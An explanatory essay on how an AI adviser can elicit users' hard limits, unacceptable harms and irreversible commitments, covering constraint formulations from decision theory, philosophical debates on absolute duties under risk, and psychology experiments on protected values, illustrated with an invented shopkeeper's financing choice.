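# Asking users for their hard limits: unacceptable harms and irreversible commitments in AI-assisted decisions

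## What it means to ask for limits before giving advice

Preference elicitation is the practice of getting a person to state or reveal what they want, through questions, examples or choices, so that an adviser or software can help them decide. Most elicitation concerns what a person would like, such as a cheaper flight or a larger flat, but a narrower form concerns what they would refuse. Before an AI system compares any options, it asks the user which outcomes they would not accept whatever the gain, what they have already promised to others, and which steps they could not realistically undo. It then looks for the best of the remaining options.

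Asking for limits first matters because an ordinary comparison weighs advantages against disadvantages, and a large enough advantage can make up for almost anything. A limit rules out an option before the weighing begins. Computer scientists call such a limit a hard constraint, which an option must meet to be considered at all. A soft constraint is a preference that can be outweighed. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system whose users label their own requirements as hard or soft. In its cooking example, a guest's gluten sensitivity is a strict rule, while the choice between spaghetti and penne is a matter of taste.

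### A shop, a house and a promise

In an invented example, a woman wants to open a small shop and asks an AI system how to finance it. She has found three plans. A bank will lend her the full 60,000 pounds at a low rate, with her house as security. The landlord of a shopping arcade will pay for the fittings if she signs a five-year lease at 1,500 pounds a month, which she can't leave early and which requires her to open six days a week. Or she can take a smaller, unsecured loan of 20,000 pounds at a higher rate and start in a market unit rented by the quarter.

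Suppose she asks which plan is best. The system compares the costs and replies, "Take the bank loan. It has the lowest rate and leaves you a reserve for the first winter." This is reasonable advice given the facts in her message.

Now suppose the system asks first, "Is there anything that must not happen, even if the shop might do very well?" She answers that she cannot lose the house. The system asks what she has already promised to other people, and she says that she and her brother share the care of their father, which takes up three of her days each week. "Which of these plans could you not afford to back out of?" She had not thought about the lease that way. Five years' rent comes to 90,000 pounds, and if the shop closed with the rent still due, she would be ruined. "Then I would drop the bank loan," the system replies. "The arcade only works if the landlord accepts shorter hours and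 lets you leave after a year, so I would ask him before signing. Otherwise I would start with the market unit." Her limits leave her with a higher interest rate and a smaller shop, but she does not risk the house.

Her three answers are of different kinds. Losing the house is an unacceptable harm, an outcome that the user says no benefit would justify. The arrangement with her brother is a standing commitment, an existing obligation that advice has to respect. The lease would be an irreversible commitment, a new step that cannot be undone on terms the user would accept. Whether a step is irreversible depends on the person as well as the contract, since a chain with forty branches could pay off the same lease and leave. An irreversible commitment doesn't have to be ruled out, because people sign leases and sell family houses for good reasons. The question is meant to help her decide on the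 lease knowingly.

Even her plainest answer, "I cannot lose the house," is ambiguous. An unsecured loan still puts the house at some risk, because a lender who wins in court may be able to enforce the debt against her property. If she means that she will accept no risk at all, the market unit may be ruled out too. Her constraints would then be infeasible, meaning that no available option satisfies them all. More likely, she means that the risk must be very small, and the system has to find out how small.

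In practice, people also discover some of their limits while looking at options. *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026) reports that people planning trips noticed new constraints while studying example plans and adjusted old ones once they saw what was feasible. The shopkeeper discovered her difficulty with the lease only because she had a lease to look at. Asking first therefore means asking before the system recommends anything, and the system can still show her some options along the way.

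### Who acts, and whose rule it is

An AI system can advise a person or act on their behalf, and Brafman and Domshlak, in a tutorial on how software handles preferences, count both as reasons to understand what users want. Advising and acting carry different risks. If the system only recommends a plan, the shopkeeper still decides whether to sign the loan papers. If it has access to her email and bank account, it could submit the application itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues that systems that only output recommendations usually have limited potential for harm, whereas systems with direct control over the world can cause harm that people may not be able to correct.

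The argument relies on the user as a last check, and some evidence suggests that asking questions weakens that check. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions with an AI assistant. Each decision came with stated requirements and some open preferences. For example, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose between installing it themselves and hiring someone. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then saw three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement. The participants who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they spent less time checking and accepted more answers unchanged, including faulty ones. They were most likely to miss a fault when it was in the part of the decision that a question had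 covered.

The researchers set the requirements in this experiment, and a person may well protect her own house more carefully than a fictional deadline for a lock. The questions also concerned preferences, not limits. Still, the result means we can't assume that asking is harmless because the user will catch whatever the system gets wrong.

The user's limits also differ from the rules that a developer builds into a model. A rule against helping to forge accounts applies to every user and mostly protects other people, and the shopkeeper cannot lift it. Her refusal to stake the house is her own decision, which doesn't bind anyone else and which she may change next year. Developers publish many of their rules, but these give her little protection here. Borrowing against a house is legal and common, so a model could follow every rule and still recommend it.

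Other hard constraints come from neither the user nor the developer. The bank has a lending ceiling, and the market hall has a fixed number of units. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) use "hard constraints" to mean facts of this sort, which determine the feasible versions of a product or system. The user contributes preferences among those versions. A system that asks for limits lets the user contribute hard constraints too, and it can't check these against a catalogue or price list.

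### Where the practice comes from

The oldest of its three sources is decision analysis, which helps people choose by modelling what they value. In *Survey of Preference Elicitation Methods*, Chen and Pu (2004) begin with a procedure by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa and apply it to a search for a flat. The analyst asks the client to name a walking time such that cutting the walk from 60 minutes to that time is worth as much as cutting it from that time to zero. The client answers 40. After more questions about distance, size and trade-offs between the two, the analyst calculates a weight of 0.61 for distance and 0.39 for size. For *n* attributes the method needs at least 5*n* − 1 questions, or 49 for a choice with ten attributes. The client must answer each one by saying how much of one thing is worth how much of another, so a client who refuses a trade altogether has no proper way to answer.

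Later software shortened the interview. The FindMe programs, a family of shopping and restaurant guides that Chen and Pu also describe, turned a user's goals into ranked constraints on a database search. When the search returned too few results, the program dropped the lowest-ranked constraint and searched again. This is sensible for restaurants, but a condition that software may drop is a soft constraint, regardless of what it is called.

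*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) examines whether a pregnant woman should have a test for Down's syndrome that carries a risk of miscarriage. Standard clinical practice was to recommend tests to all women above 35. In the paper's model, the right choice depended heavily on how each patient regarded the possible outcomes, so a single rule would rarely suit everyone. The program started from what was known about other patients' values, asked whichever question was expected to improve the decision most, and stopped when further answers were expected to make little difference.

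The second source is a worry in AI safety about side effects. Amodei and colleagues imagined a robot that has to move a box across a room. If its designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but not for every other thing in the room that somebody would mind losing. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small test environment modelled on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and focused on effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. Much of this work looked for a general measure of impact that would make asking users unnecessary. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) pointed out that many side effects are bad because they go against a particular user's preferences, and that a system needs the user's feedback to know how much of its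 task to give up to avoid them.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) argue in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* that users lack the time, patience or foresight to list everything a household robot must leave alone. Their robot therefore treats whatever the user has not explicitly permitted as forbidden, then asks the user questions, called queries, about the few items where permission would help most. This cautious default suits a robot better than an adviser, because a financial adviser, for example, could recommend nothing if every unmentioned consequence were forbidden.

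The third source is language models, because they can interview people in ordinary words. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 question people for five minutes on matters such as which articles they like to read and when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases, often more accurately from the interview than from descriptions people had written themselves. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. Li and colleagues defined a good method as one that minimizes a weighted sum of the effort required of the user and the gap between the model's choices and the user's own. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) combined this kind of interview with older statistical methods for choosing questions.

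Assistants in everyday use rarely do any of this. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, examined 5,000 real requests to a commercial assistant and found that more than half lacked critical information. Seven language models, ranging from small to frontier, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11 per cent of those cases, and the larger models were not clearly better. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) gave models a person's plan and only some of that person's goals, and none of the models asked about the rest. Zhang, Bao and colleagues attribute the lack of questions to training that rewards direct answers. A model they trained to ask obtained missing information on over 88 per cent of vague requests, although the users were simulated. The information missing from their requests was mostly ordinary, such as the budget for a laptop, and the figures do not measure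 how often a model would ask about a limit.

A user could state her limits in the opening message. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) lists this as one option, along with a single request from the model and an interview over several turns. But *When and What to Ask* (2026) notes that people without expert knowledge often leave out key constraints. The shopkeeper did so because she did not know that the lease was a problem.

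### Five premises

The case for asking first rests on five claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. The limits differ between people. If nearly everyone refused the same things, a developer could write the refusals down once and spare users the questions. Surveys that put identical choices to many people can show how wide the differences are.
2. The system cannot safely guess them. Researchers can test this by hiding part of a person's wishes from a model and comparing its guesses with the truth. A model that guesses right nine times in ten may be good enough to pick a hotel, and still not good enough to decide what a person should mortgage.
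3. People can state them. Here the evidence comes mainly from psychology: experiments that ask the same person again in other words or on another day, and studies that compare what people said they would refuse with what they later accepted.
4. The statement is worth the user's effort. Decision theory can estimate how much an answer would improve the choice, and user studies can measure time and fatigue. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* gives the principle that a system can safely do without any answer that costs more to obtain than it contributes. Chajewska and colleagues added the practical warning that few people will use a tool that needs an interview of several hours.
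5. The system will honour it. The direct test is to give models explicit limits and count the recommendations that break them, in long conversations as well as short ones. Experiments on whether users notice a breach belong here too.

If asking for limits is a mistake, the harm depends on why. If people's limits are much alike, or a model can predict them well, the shopkeeper has wasted a few minutes. If she cannot state her limits reliably, the system may treat a passing mood as an absolute rule and reject the plan that would have served her best. If the system asks about the house and then recommends the bank loan anyway, she may be worse off than if it had never asked, because being asked gives her a reason to read the loan agreement less carefully.

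## Hard constraints, thresholds and prices

Once the shopkeeper has said that she cannot lose her house, the system has to turn her statement into a rule for comparing plans. Several rules fit what she said, and they lead to different plans. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the system has estimated what each plan would earn her over five years, excluding the value of the house, and how likely she would be to lose the house in that time. Plan A, the bank loan secured on the house, earns £100,000 with a 2 per cent chance of losing it. Plan B, the arcade on renegotiated terms, earns £60,000 with a 0.1 per cent chance. Plan C, the market unit, earns £40,000 with a 0.01 per cent chance.

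### Four ways to write "this must not happen"

Write *g*(*x*) for the gain from plan *x* and *p*(*x*) for the chance that it costs her the house.

| Rule | How the system chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Keep only plans with *p*(*x*) = 0, then take the highest *g*(*x*) | No plan is left |
| Chance constraint | Keep only plans with *p*(*x*) ≤ ε, then take the highest *g*(*x*) | B, if ε is 0.5 per cent |
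| Lexical order | Take the lowest *p*(*x*), and use *g*(*x*) only to break ties | C |
| Penalty | Take the highest *g*(*x*) − *L* × *p*(*x*) | A, B or C, depending on *L* |

A filter works for conditions that the system can check with certainty, such as "Do not pledge the house." A fails this condition, B and C pass, and the system recommends B. A filter on an outcome would reject every plan, because no plan can guarantee that the outcome will be avoided. For example, illness could leave her unable to pay her debts even if she never opens a shop.

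A chance constraint permits the harm up to a stated probability. *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959) presented the idea as a tool for planning over time under uncertainty. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) showed that a planner can sometimes replace such a problem with one that contains no random quantities. For example, suppose the shopkeeper's losses in her first winter follow a bell curve with an average of 10,000 pounds and a standard deviation of 6,000 pounds. To keep the chance of running out of money at 0.5 per cent, she needs a reserve of 10,000 + 2.58 × 6,000, or about 25,500 pounds. That amount is far easier for her to check than a probability. But the calculation assumes a bell curve, and a real shop may have more very bad winters than that implies.

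Philosophers use a lexical order for duties that they think always come first. Martin Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, works with the view that one must never take an innocent life to spare any number of people a mild headache. He gives each outcome two scores. A death scores (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), and the second number counts only when the first numbers are equal, just as a dictionary uses the second letter only to order words that share the first. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* (2021) puts the precautionary principle into the same form. A lexical order is extreme for the shopkeeper, because her earnings would count only when the estimated probabilities tied exactly, which almost never happens. It leads to plan C, but it would also favour a plan that earned her nothing and carried a risk of 0.009 per cent.

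Treating nearly equal risks as ties can give the system circular preferences. Suppose differences of up to 0.05 percentage points count as ties, and three plans have risks of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.02 per cent and gains of 60, 50 and 40. The system prefers the plan earning 60 to the plan earning 50, and the plan earning 50 to the plan earning 40, because the risks in each pair tie and the higher gain decides. Yet it prefers the plan earning 40 to the plan earning 60, whose risk is 0.08 points higher. Tversky (1969) showed in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that people's own choices can also be circular in predictable ways.

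Smith uses a fixed threshold instead. He counts any risk below it as zero and applies the lexical order to the rest. With the threshold at 0.5 per cent, the shopkeeper gets plan B, as she does with the chance constraint. The two rules differ when every plan is too risky. If her only plans had risks of 2 and 1 per cent, the chance constraint would reject both, while Smith's rule would pick the one with the 1 per cent risk.

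### The price of a house

With a penalty, the system subtracts an amount *L* for losing the house, multiplied by the chance that she loses it. In thousands of pounds, plan A then scores 100 − 0.02*L* and plan B scores 60 − 0.001*L*. The scores are equal when 0.019*L* = 40, which makes *L* about 2,105. The same calculation for B and C gives about 22,222. So the system recommends A if *L* is below 2.1 million pounds, B if it is between 2.1 and 22.2 million, and C if it is higher. If the system used the market price of an ordinary house, such as 300,000 pounds, A would score far higher than the other plans. By refusing plan A, she implies that the house is worth at least seven times that price to her.

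An infinite penalty, meant to express "not at any gain", makes it impossible to compare options that all carry some risk of the harm. Smith imagines a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is 20 per cent with one drug, 1 per cent with another and tiny with the third. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so all three drugs score the same and the doctor may give the most dangerous one. The shopkeeper's three plans would tie for the same reason.

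The penalty therefore has to be finite. However large it is, it is a soft constraint, because a large enough gain can outweigh it. If *L* is 10,000, a plan with the same 2 per cent risk as A would beat B if it earned more than 250.

A soft constraint can still produce very cautious advice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* retells an example by the philosopher Frank Jackson about a physician, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and one would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. With any sensible penalty for death, Jill would choose the first drug without needing an absolute limit, even though she knows one of the others would work better.

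A chance constraint has a different weakness: it ignores differences in risk below the cap. A plan earning 61 with a risk of 0.49 per cent would beat plan B, so the shopkeeper would run almost five times the risk for an extra thousand pounds. A plan with a risk of 0.51 per cent would be rejected even if it earned ten million. The system can avoid choosing the riskier plan over plan B by using both rules. It discards every plan above 0.5 per cent and ranks the rest with a penalty. With *L* at 10,000, the plan earning 61 scores 12 and plan B scores 50.

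### Vetoes, eliminations and aspirations

Other methods set limits without using prices. *ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Mousseau and Roy, 2016) surveys a family of decision aids that Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the consultancy SEMA began developing in the mid-1960s. These methods compare options in pairs. Option *a* outranks option *b*, meaning that it counts as at least as good, if criteria with enough combined weight support that judgement and no criterion vetoes it. According to the lecture notes *Outranking methods* (2019), *a* cannot outrank *b* when *g*ⱼ(*a*) < *g*ⱼ(*b*) − *v*ⱼ, where *g*ⱼ is an option's score on criterion *j* and *v*ⱼ is the veto threshold. This holds regardless of the weight of the criteria supporting *a*.

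Suppose the shopkeeper sets a veto threshold of one percentage point on the risk to her house. Plan A is 1.99 points riskier than C, so it cannot outrank C, whatever its earnings, hours or location. A would face no veto against a plan with a 1.5 per cent risk, because the gap is only half a point. A veto depends on the difference between two options, so a person who would refuse a 2 per cent risk in any case also needs a cap on the risk itself. Dias and Mousseau (2006) developed a way to infer veto thresholds from a person's judgements about example options, so that the person doesn't have to name a number.

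*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) describes how people narrow down a choice. A person picks a feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. More important features are more likely to be picked at each step. The order in which features are picked can decide which option remains. If the shopkeeper happens to begin with "open by spring", she may drop the arcade before she has thought about the house.

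Choices that look like firm limits may be shortcuts. Someone who skips every flat without a balcony when scrolling through advertisements might gladly take such a flat at half the rent. Sawtooth Software's *Motivation for Adaptive CBC* reports that in a study of products with nine attributes, 85 per cent of respondents' choices were consistent with each person looking for at most four particular features. Sawtooth sells survey software and was promoting a new method, but its explanation is plausible: respondents had to simplify because they typically spent only 12 to 15 seconds on each choice.

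In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people set a minimum, or aspiration level, *k*ᵢ for each thing they care about. An option is satisfactory if, in each of its possible outcomes, the pay-off *V*ᵢ is at least *k*ᵢ for every *i*. The person takes the first satisfactory option they find, without having to say how much of one thing they would trade for another. But Simon expected aspiration levels to fall when satisfactory options are hard to find, so they are soft constraints.

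He also reported that when he gave students and friends a problem in which one option promised "very large profit or ruin", they disliked it and tried to invent new options that depended less on luck. The adviser in the shop example did much the same by suggesting a lease with shorter hours and an early exit. If no plan meets a user's limits, the system should look for another plan before asking her to give up a limit.

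### How small risks add up

A limit of "at most 0.5 per cent" is incomplete until the user states the period it covers. If the shopkeeper accepts a 0.5 per cent risk in each of 20 independent decisions, her chance of keeping the house through all of them is 0.995²⁰, or about 90.5 per cent, so her total risk is about 9.5 per cent. In general, *n* independent decisions, each with risk ε, carry a total risk of 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Twenty decisions as safe as plan B carry a total risk of almost 2 per cent, about the same as plan A carries in one. To keep the total over 20 decisions at 0.5 per cent, she could accept a risk of only about 0.025 per cent in each, and only plan C of her three plans would meet that limit.

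An assistant that advises her on a loan, then insurance, then a van can keep each decision within the cap and still let her exceed it overall. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* studies problems in which the planner limits the joint probability of several events, as she needs to. The calculation also has to allow for shared causes. If one recession would make several of her ventures fail together, the total is lower than 9.5 per cent.

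If the system applies the cap to the five years after each new decision, she gets her full allowance back every time she comes through a risk safely. A cap with fixed dates avoids this by counting the risks she has already taken.

Small risks can also add up within a single plan. The 2 per cent risk of plan A might come from ten causes, such as illness, a fire in the shop and a rise in interest rates, each with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. A system that checked the causes one at a time would find all of them below 0.5 per cent. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that any rule for ignoring improbable possibilities depends on how one divides them up. The shopkeeper's limit therefore has to apply to the total probability of losing the house, whatever the cause.

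### Does anyone have an absolute limit?

Standard decision theory leaves little room for absolute limits. Under its continuity axiom, if a person ranks three outcomes as best, middling and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good to them as the middling one. For the shopkeeper, the best outcome is a thriving shop and a safe house, the middling one is no shop and a safe house, and the worst is losing the house. If she accepts the gamble at some odds, the house has a finite price. If a 1 per cent risk is the most she would run to gain 100, then *L* is 100 divided by 0.01, or 10,000.

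Everyday behaviour seems to support the axiom. Smith points out that many of us would drive to a pharmacy to fetch painkillers for a friend, even though the drive could kill someone. A homeowner who puts off rewiring an old house accepts a slightly higher risk of fire to save money.

But accepting a tiny risk of a harm is different from accepting the harm itself at a high enough price. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Littlejohn suggest in *Absolutism and its Limits* that the total value of minor goods may never pass a certain level, however many of them there are. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, also defend absolute moral priorities using ordinary expected utility.

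The idea gives the shopkeeper a real limit. Suppose no amount of money could be worth more to her than *M*, because the tenth million would change little in her life, and let *L* be how bad losing the house would be on the same scale. A risk *p* is worth taking only if the value of the gain exceeds *p* × *L*, so no gain can justify a risk greater than *M*/*L*. If the house matters 200 times as much to her as any amount of money could, that maximum is 0.5 per cent. She can satisfy continuity and still truthfully say that no amount of money would make her accept a greater risk. Smith objects that in ethics this approach gives one person's headache less weight than another's, but the objection doesn't arise when all the gains are one person's money.

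A second reply is that some limits concern a person's own acts. The rule "I will not pledge my house" doesn't rate how bad outcomes are, so continuity doesn't apply to it, and someone who adopts it normally knows whether she has signed such a pledge. But the rule covers less than she may think. An unsecured lender can still sue her, and she could miss a clause in a guarantee that pledges the house in other words.

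A limit can also protect people from their own bad calculations. Simon saw no evidence that people can do the calculations that classical theory requires when a choice is at all complex. The 0.1 per cent risk of plan B is an estimate. If there is one chance in 20 that the estimate is wrong, and the true risk in that case is 20 per cent, her overall risk is about 1.1 per cent. A person who knows that she trusts favourable forecasts too much may do better with a fixed rule, even if it sometimes rules out a good plan. This is an argument for rules that she can check without a forecast, such as not pledging the house, because a cap of 0.5 per cent is only as reliable as the estimate that the system compares with it.

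### Absolute duties under uncertainty

Philosophers have tested thresholds most closely in the debate over absolute moral duties. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Jackson and Smith imagine a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and nobody knows whether he is endangering them on purpose. If it is absolutely wrong to kill him when he is not, the question is how sure one must be that he is before shooting.

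*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) sets out three answers to how likely an act must be to break the duty before it is ruled out. If any chance is enough, almost everything is forbidden, since anything one does might break a promise one has forgotten. If only certainty is enough, the duty hardly ever applies. The third answer is a threshold between the two, but Jackson and Smith object that a threshold can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair. Suppose one must be 95 per cent sure that a skier is guilty before shooting him, and there are two skiers, each 96 per cent likely to be guilty. One may shoot either of them, but not both, because the chance that both are guilty is only about 92 per cent. Huemer finds this paradoxical, because two acts that are each right regardless of the other should be right together.

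Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that each act should be judged separately. People who run criminal courts foresee that they will convict some innocent defendants, but they do not intend to, provided that the evidence meets the required standard in every case. One could instead apply the threshold to the whole series of acts. Huemer answers that the combined risk over millions of trials would then exceed the threshold, even if the standard of proof in each trial were a thousand times stricter than the threshold.

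Huemer also considers a cap on the risk to each individual and gives a counterexample. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. A cap of 10 per cent per person would forbid shooting the man but allow destroying a city, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10 per cent. Huemer prefers to give up absolute duties. On his view, if a reason has weight *W* when its condition certainly holds, it has weight *p* × *W* when the condition holds with probability *p*, which is the penalty rule. Lazar's *In dubious battle* also rejects a threshold standard for decisions about killing.

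These objections have much less force against the shopkeeper's limit, which concerns one owner and one house. It would be unjust for a defendant's fate to depend on how many people the same jury had already convicted, but the shopkeeper can fairly refuse a second loan because of the risk she took with the first. She can apply the threshold to her total risk over a stated period, in the same way that households manage their spending. The difficulty returns when a limit protects several people. If she accepts a 0.1 per cent risk of serious injury for each of 50 employees, the chance that at least one is seriously injured is almost 5 per cent.

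### What a limit must specify

A limit that a system can apply has five parts.

1. The outcome. "Losing the house" could mean that a court forces a sale, that she sells to pay her debts, or that she has to let it for a year. She also has to say whether every cause counts.
2. Who bears it. If her father lives in the house, he would lose his home too. When a limit covers several people, the user has to decide whether the cap applies to each person or to the whole group.
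3. The probability. This may be a number, or the user may forbid an act outright. A number can refer to the total chance of the harm or only to what the plan adds, since some risk exists even if she does nothing.
4. The period. It needs a beginning and an end, and the user has to say which decisions count towards the same total.
5. The exceptions. She might stake the house to pay for her father's care. If she would also stake it for a certain sum of money, she has named a price, and a penalty represents her wishes better than a hard constraint.

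A complete version for the shopkeeper might be: "I will not sign anything that gives a lender a claim on my house. Until the end of 2031, all my business decisions together may add at most 0.5 per cent to the chance that I have to give it up, for whatever reason. The only exception is paying for my father's care." Plan A breaks the first sentence. Plan B is acceptable and uses a fifth of the allowance, which leaves 0.4 per cent for all her other business decisions together until then.

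## Harms people call unacceptable

The shopkeeper's full limit, with its cap and dates, is based on the assumption that she meant it when she first said she could not lose the house. People say "never" about many things, and psychologists have tested how firmly they hold to it. The system should use a hard constraint for someone who refuses every trade, but a large penalty may be more accurate for someone who is exaggerating a strong dislike.

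Baron and Spranca set out the main concept in *Protected Values* (1997). A protected value is one that a person says must not be traded against others, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit. Researchers usually detect it by naming an action, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and asking whether the person has no objection to it, would accept it for a great enough benefit, or finds it unacceptable "no matter how great the benefits". Anyone who picks the last answer counts as having a protected value.

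*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) examines taboo trade-offs, which set such a value against money or something else that people buy and sell. *Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices* (Bartels and Medin) gives the examples of auctioning body parts and selling securities that bet on terrorist attacks. People reject these exchanges on moral grounds. The shopkeeper could discuss the price of her house with an estate agent, but she might well take offence if the system asked what she would charge to leave her father alone on Thursdays. *What's bad is easy* describes the protest answers people give to such questions in surveys, for example that all the money in the world would not be enough. A system that entered a protest answer into its calculations as a price would misread it, because the person is refusing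 to trade.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) summarises further properties that researchers have claimed for protected values. People with such a value care about their own part in the harm. For example, those who want to protect forests say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. They also tend to say that destroying a large forest is no worse than destroying a small one. They object more to acts than to omissions, so they are less willing than other people to destroy one forest to save several. Some who would not fell a forest for economic gain would fell it to prevent a loss.

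If the shopkeeper's refusal had all these properties, a cap on probability would misrepresent it. She would object to pledging the house however small the risk, and she would worry much less about losing it by failing to do something, such as renew her insurance.

### Seven experiments on "never"

Baron and Leshner suspected that people often call a harm unacceptable because they have not tried to think of a good enough reason for it. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students, who called 57 per cent of them unacceptable no matter how great the benefit. The rate ranged from 28 per cent for eating tuna when the fishing boats kill dolphins to 90 per cent for a company dumping its trash in a river. Half of the students rejected using genetic engineering to raise children's intelligence. A developer could perhaps write one rule about river dumping for everybody,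 but any single rule about this use of genetic engineering would be wrong for half of these students.

The interviewer then asked the students to think of benefits that would justify what they had refused. They thought of one for 53 per cent of their refusals but withdrew only about 10 per cent, so students who could imagine an exception usually still said "never".

The second experiment gave 50 people a wider choice of answers on a web page. In 38 per cent of cases, they said they could not imagine any situation in which the action was acceptable. In 28 per cent, they called it unacceptable as a general rule, with exceptions if one was sure enough. In 9 per cent, they said that real exceptions exist but people cannot recognise them, so it is best never to act. The shopkeeper would have the same reason to adopt a fixed rule if she distrusted her own forecasts.

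In the third experiment, which combined the two methods, 44 people tried to find real-world exceptions to their refusals and found one for 34 per cent of those refusals. They then dropped 40 per cent of the refusals for which they had found an exception, and 5 per cent of the others. But the share of protected values fell only from 57 to 54 per cent, because people also became stricter about some actions that nobody had challenged.

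The fourth experiment, with 63 people, added a control group and showed that the effect did not spread to other items. Among participants who had to think of exceptions for half of the items, protected values fell from 48 to 34 per cent on those items and stayed at about 46 per cent on the rest. A system that tests several limits therefore has to ask about each one. Across the experiment, participants looked for exceptions to 51 refusals. They dropped 17, kept 16 despite finding an exception, and found no exception to the other 18. In 20 of the 33 cases where they found an exception, the benefit was of the same kind as the harm, such as sacrificing some species to save more species.

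These challenges were one-sided. The instructions suggested that good enough benefits might exist and asked people to name one. Nobody asked participants who had called an action acceptable to think of reasons to refuse it. Some of the people who were challenged may have changed their answers to please the experimenter.

Next, Baron and Leshner set protected values against each other. They asked 52 people to imagine being President of the United States and having to cut programmes such as famine relief or the enforcement of civil rights laws. The 32 people whose answers allowed a comparison gave one programme priority about as often when both programmes in a pair were protected (53 per cent) as in other pairs (57 per cent). In about two thirds of the protected pairs, they saw nothing immoral in sacrificing either programme. But in 23 per cent of the protected pairs, against 12 per cent of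 the others, they said that such choices can always be avoided. The shopkeeper might likewise say that she can avoid choosing between keeping her house and paying for her father's care. The system can check this against the cost of a care home and the money she has.

The last two experiments varied the size of the risk. In the sixth, 49 people played an official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from stomach aches to the extinction of several species. The researchers counted a case as a protected value when the participant said that the wheat was acceptable only if it did no harm, or was unacceptable even then. When the benefit was certain, approval in these cases was 43 per cent at a one-in-ten-million chance of harm, 28 per cent at one in 100,000, 10 per cent at one in 1,000 and 8 per cent at one in ten. In the other cases, approval fell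 from 86 to 34 per cent over the same range.

The seventh experiment asked 52 people about ten harms and varied how many times each would occur, from once to 125 times. People with protected values accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single occurrence more than half the time. The amount of harm affected their answers as much as it affected answers about unprotected values, although people with protected values usually claim the amount doesn't matter.

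Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but their figures support this less at the risks the shopkeeper faces. At a risk of one in 1,000, the same as Plan B's, people with protected values still rejected the wheat in nine cases out of ten, even when the benefit was certain. Approval became common only at risks well below that of her safest plan.

Accepting a tiny risk of the harm doesn't prove that some gain would be enough for her to accept the harm itself, either. Baron and Leshner allow for the case, described earlier, in which the gain can be worth only so much to her. They also suggest that people may treat very low probabilities as zero, as they would under Smith's threshold. On either explanation, a chance constraint describes these people better than a filter on outcomes.

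### The same people, other answers

Bartels and Medin doubted that people with protected values are insensitive to quantity. They gave 74 students three dilemmas, including one about a dam. Opening the dam would save 20 species of fish but destroy some species downstream. Half of the students named the largest loss at which they would still open it. Those with more protected values gave lower numbers (a correlation of −0.57), as earlier studies had found. The other half answered yes or no to a series of losses, from 2 species up to 18. In this group, students with more protected values accepted higher losses (a correlation of 0.38).

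Bartels and Medin think that asking for a maximum makes people consider whether to act at all, while a list of amounts leads them to assume that some trade will take place and to try to get the best result. They compare this to selling an heirloom. The owner may not want to sell it at any price, but once she has decided to sell, her respect for it is a reason to demand a good price. Their paper also records Baron's objection that a student who answers yes to every loss on the list gets the highest score for sensitivity, though she may have decided to act regardless of the numbers.

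People can also relax a refusal when every option causes some of the harm they object to. Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, asked 396 people about felling rainforest trees, and 76 per cent called it unacceptable no matter how great the benefit. Everyone then made two choices between building one water-treatment plant and building five. In the first choice, one plant would destroy no forest and five would destroy one acre. In the second, one plant would destroy one acre and five would destroy two. The four extra plants therefore destroyed one extra acre in both choices. Among those who had called felling unacceptable, 42 per cent chose five plants when they could avoid felling entirely, and 67 per cent did so when they could not. The figures for everyone else were 68 and 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

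The pattern held with real money. American voters could have $2 donated to their own party's cause, or $4 if the opposing party also got $1 more. The larger donation was chosen by 35 per cent of voters when the alternative gave the opposing party nothing, and by 68 per cent when the opposing party would get at least $2 either way. Berman and Kupor suggest that once people have to break a principle, they want enough in return to make it worthwhile.

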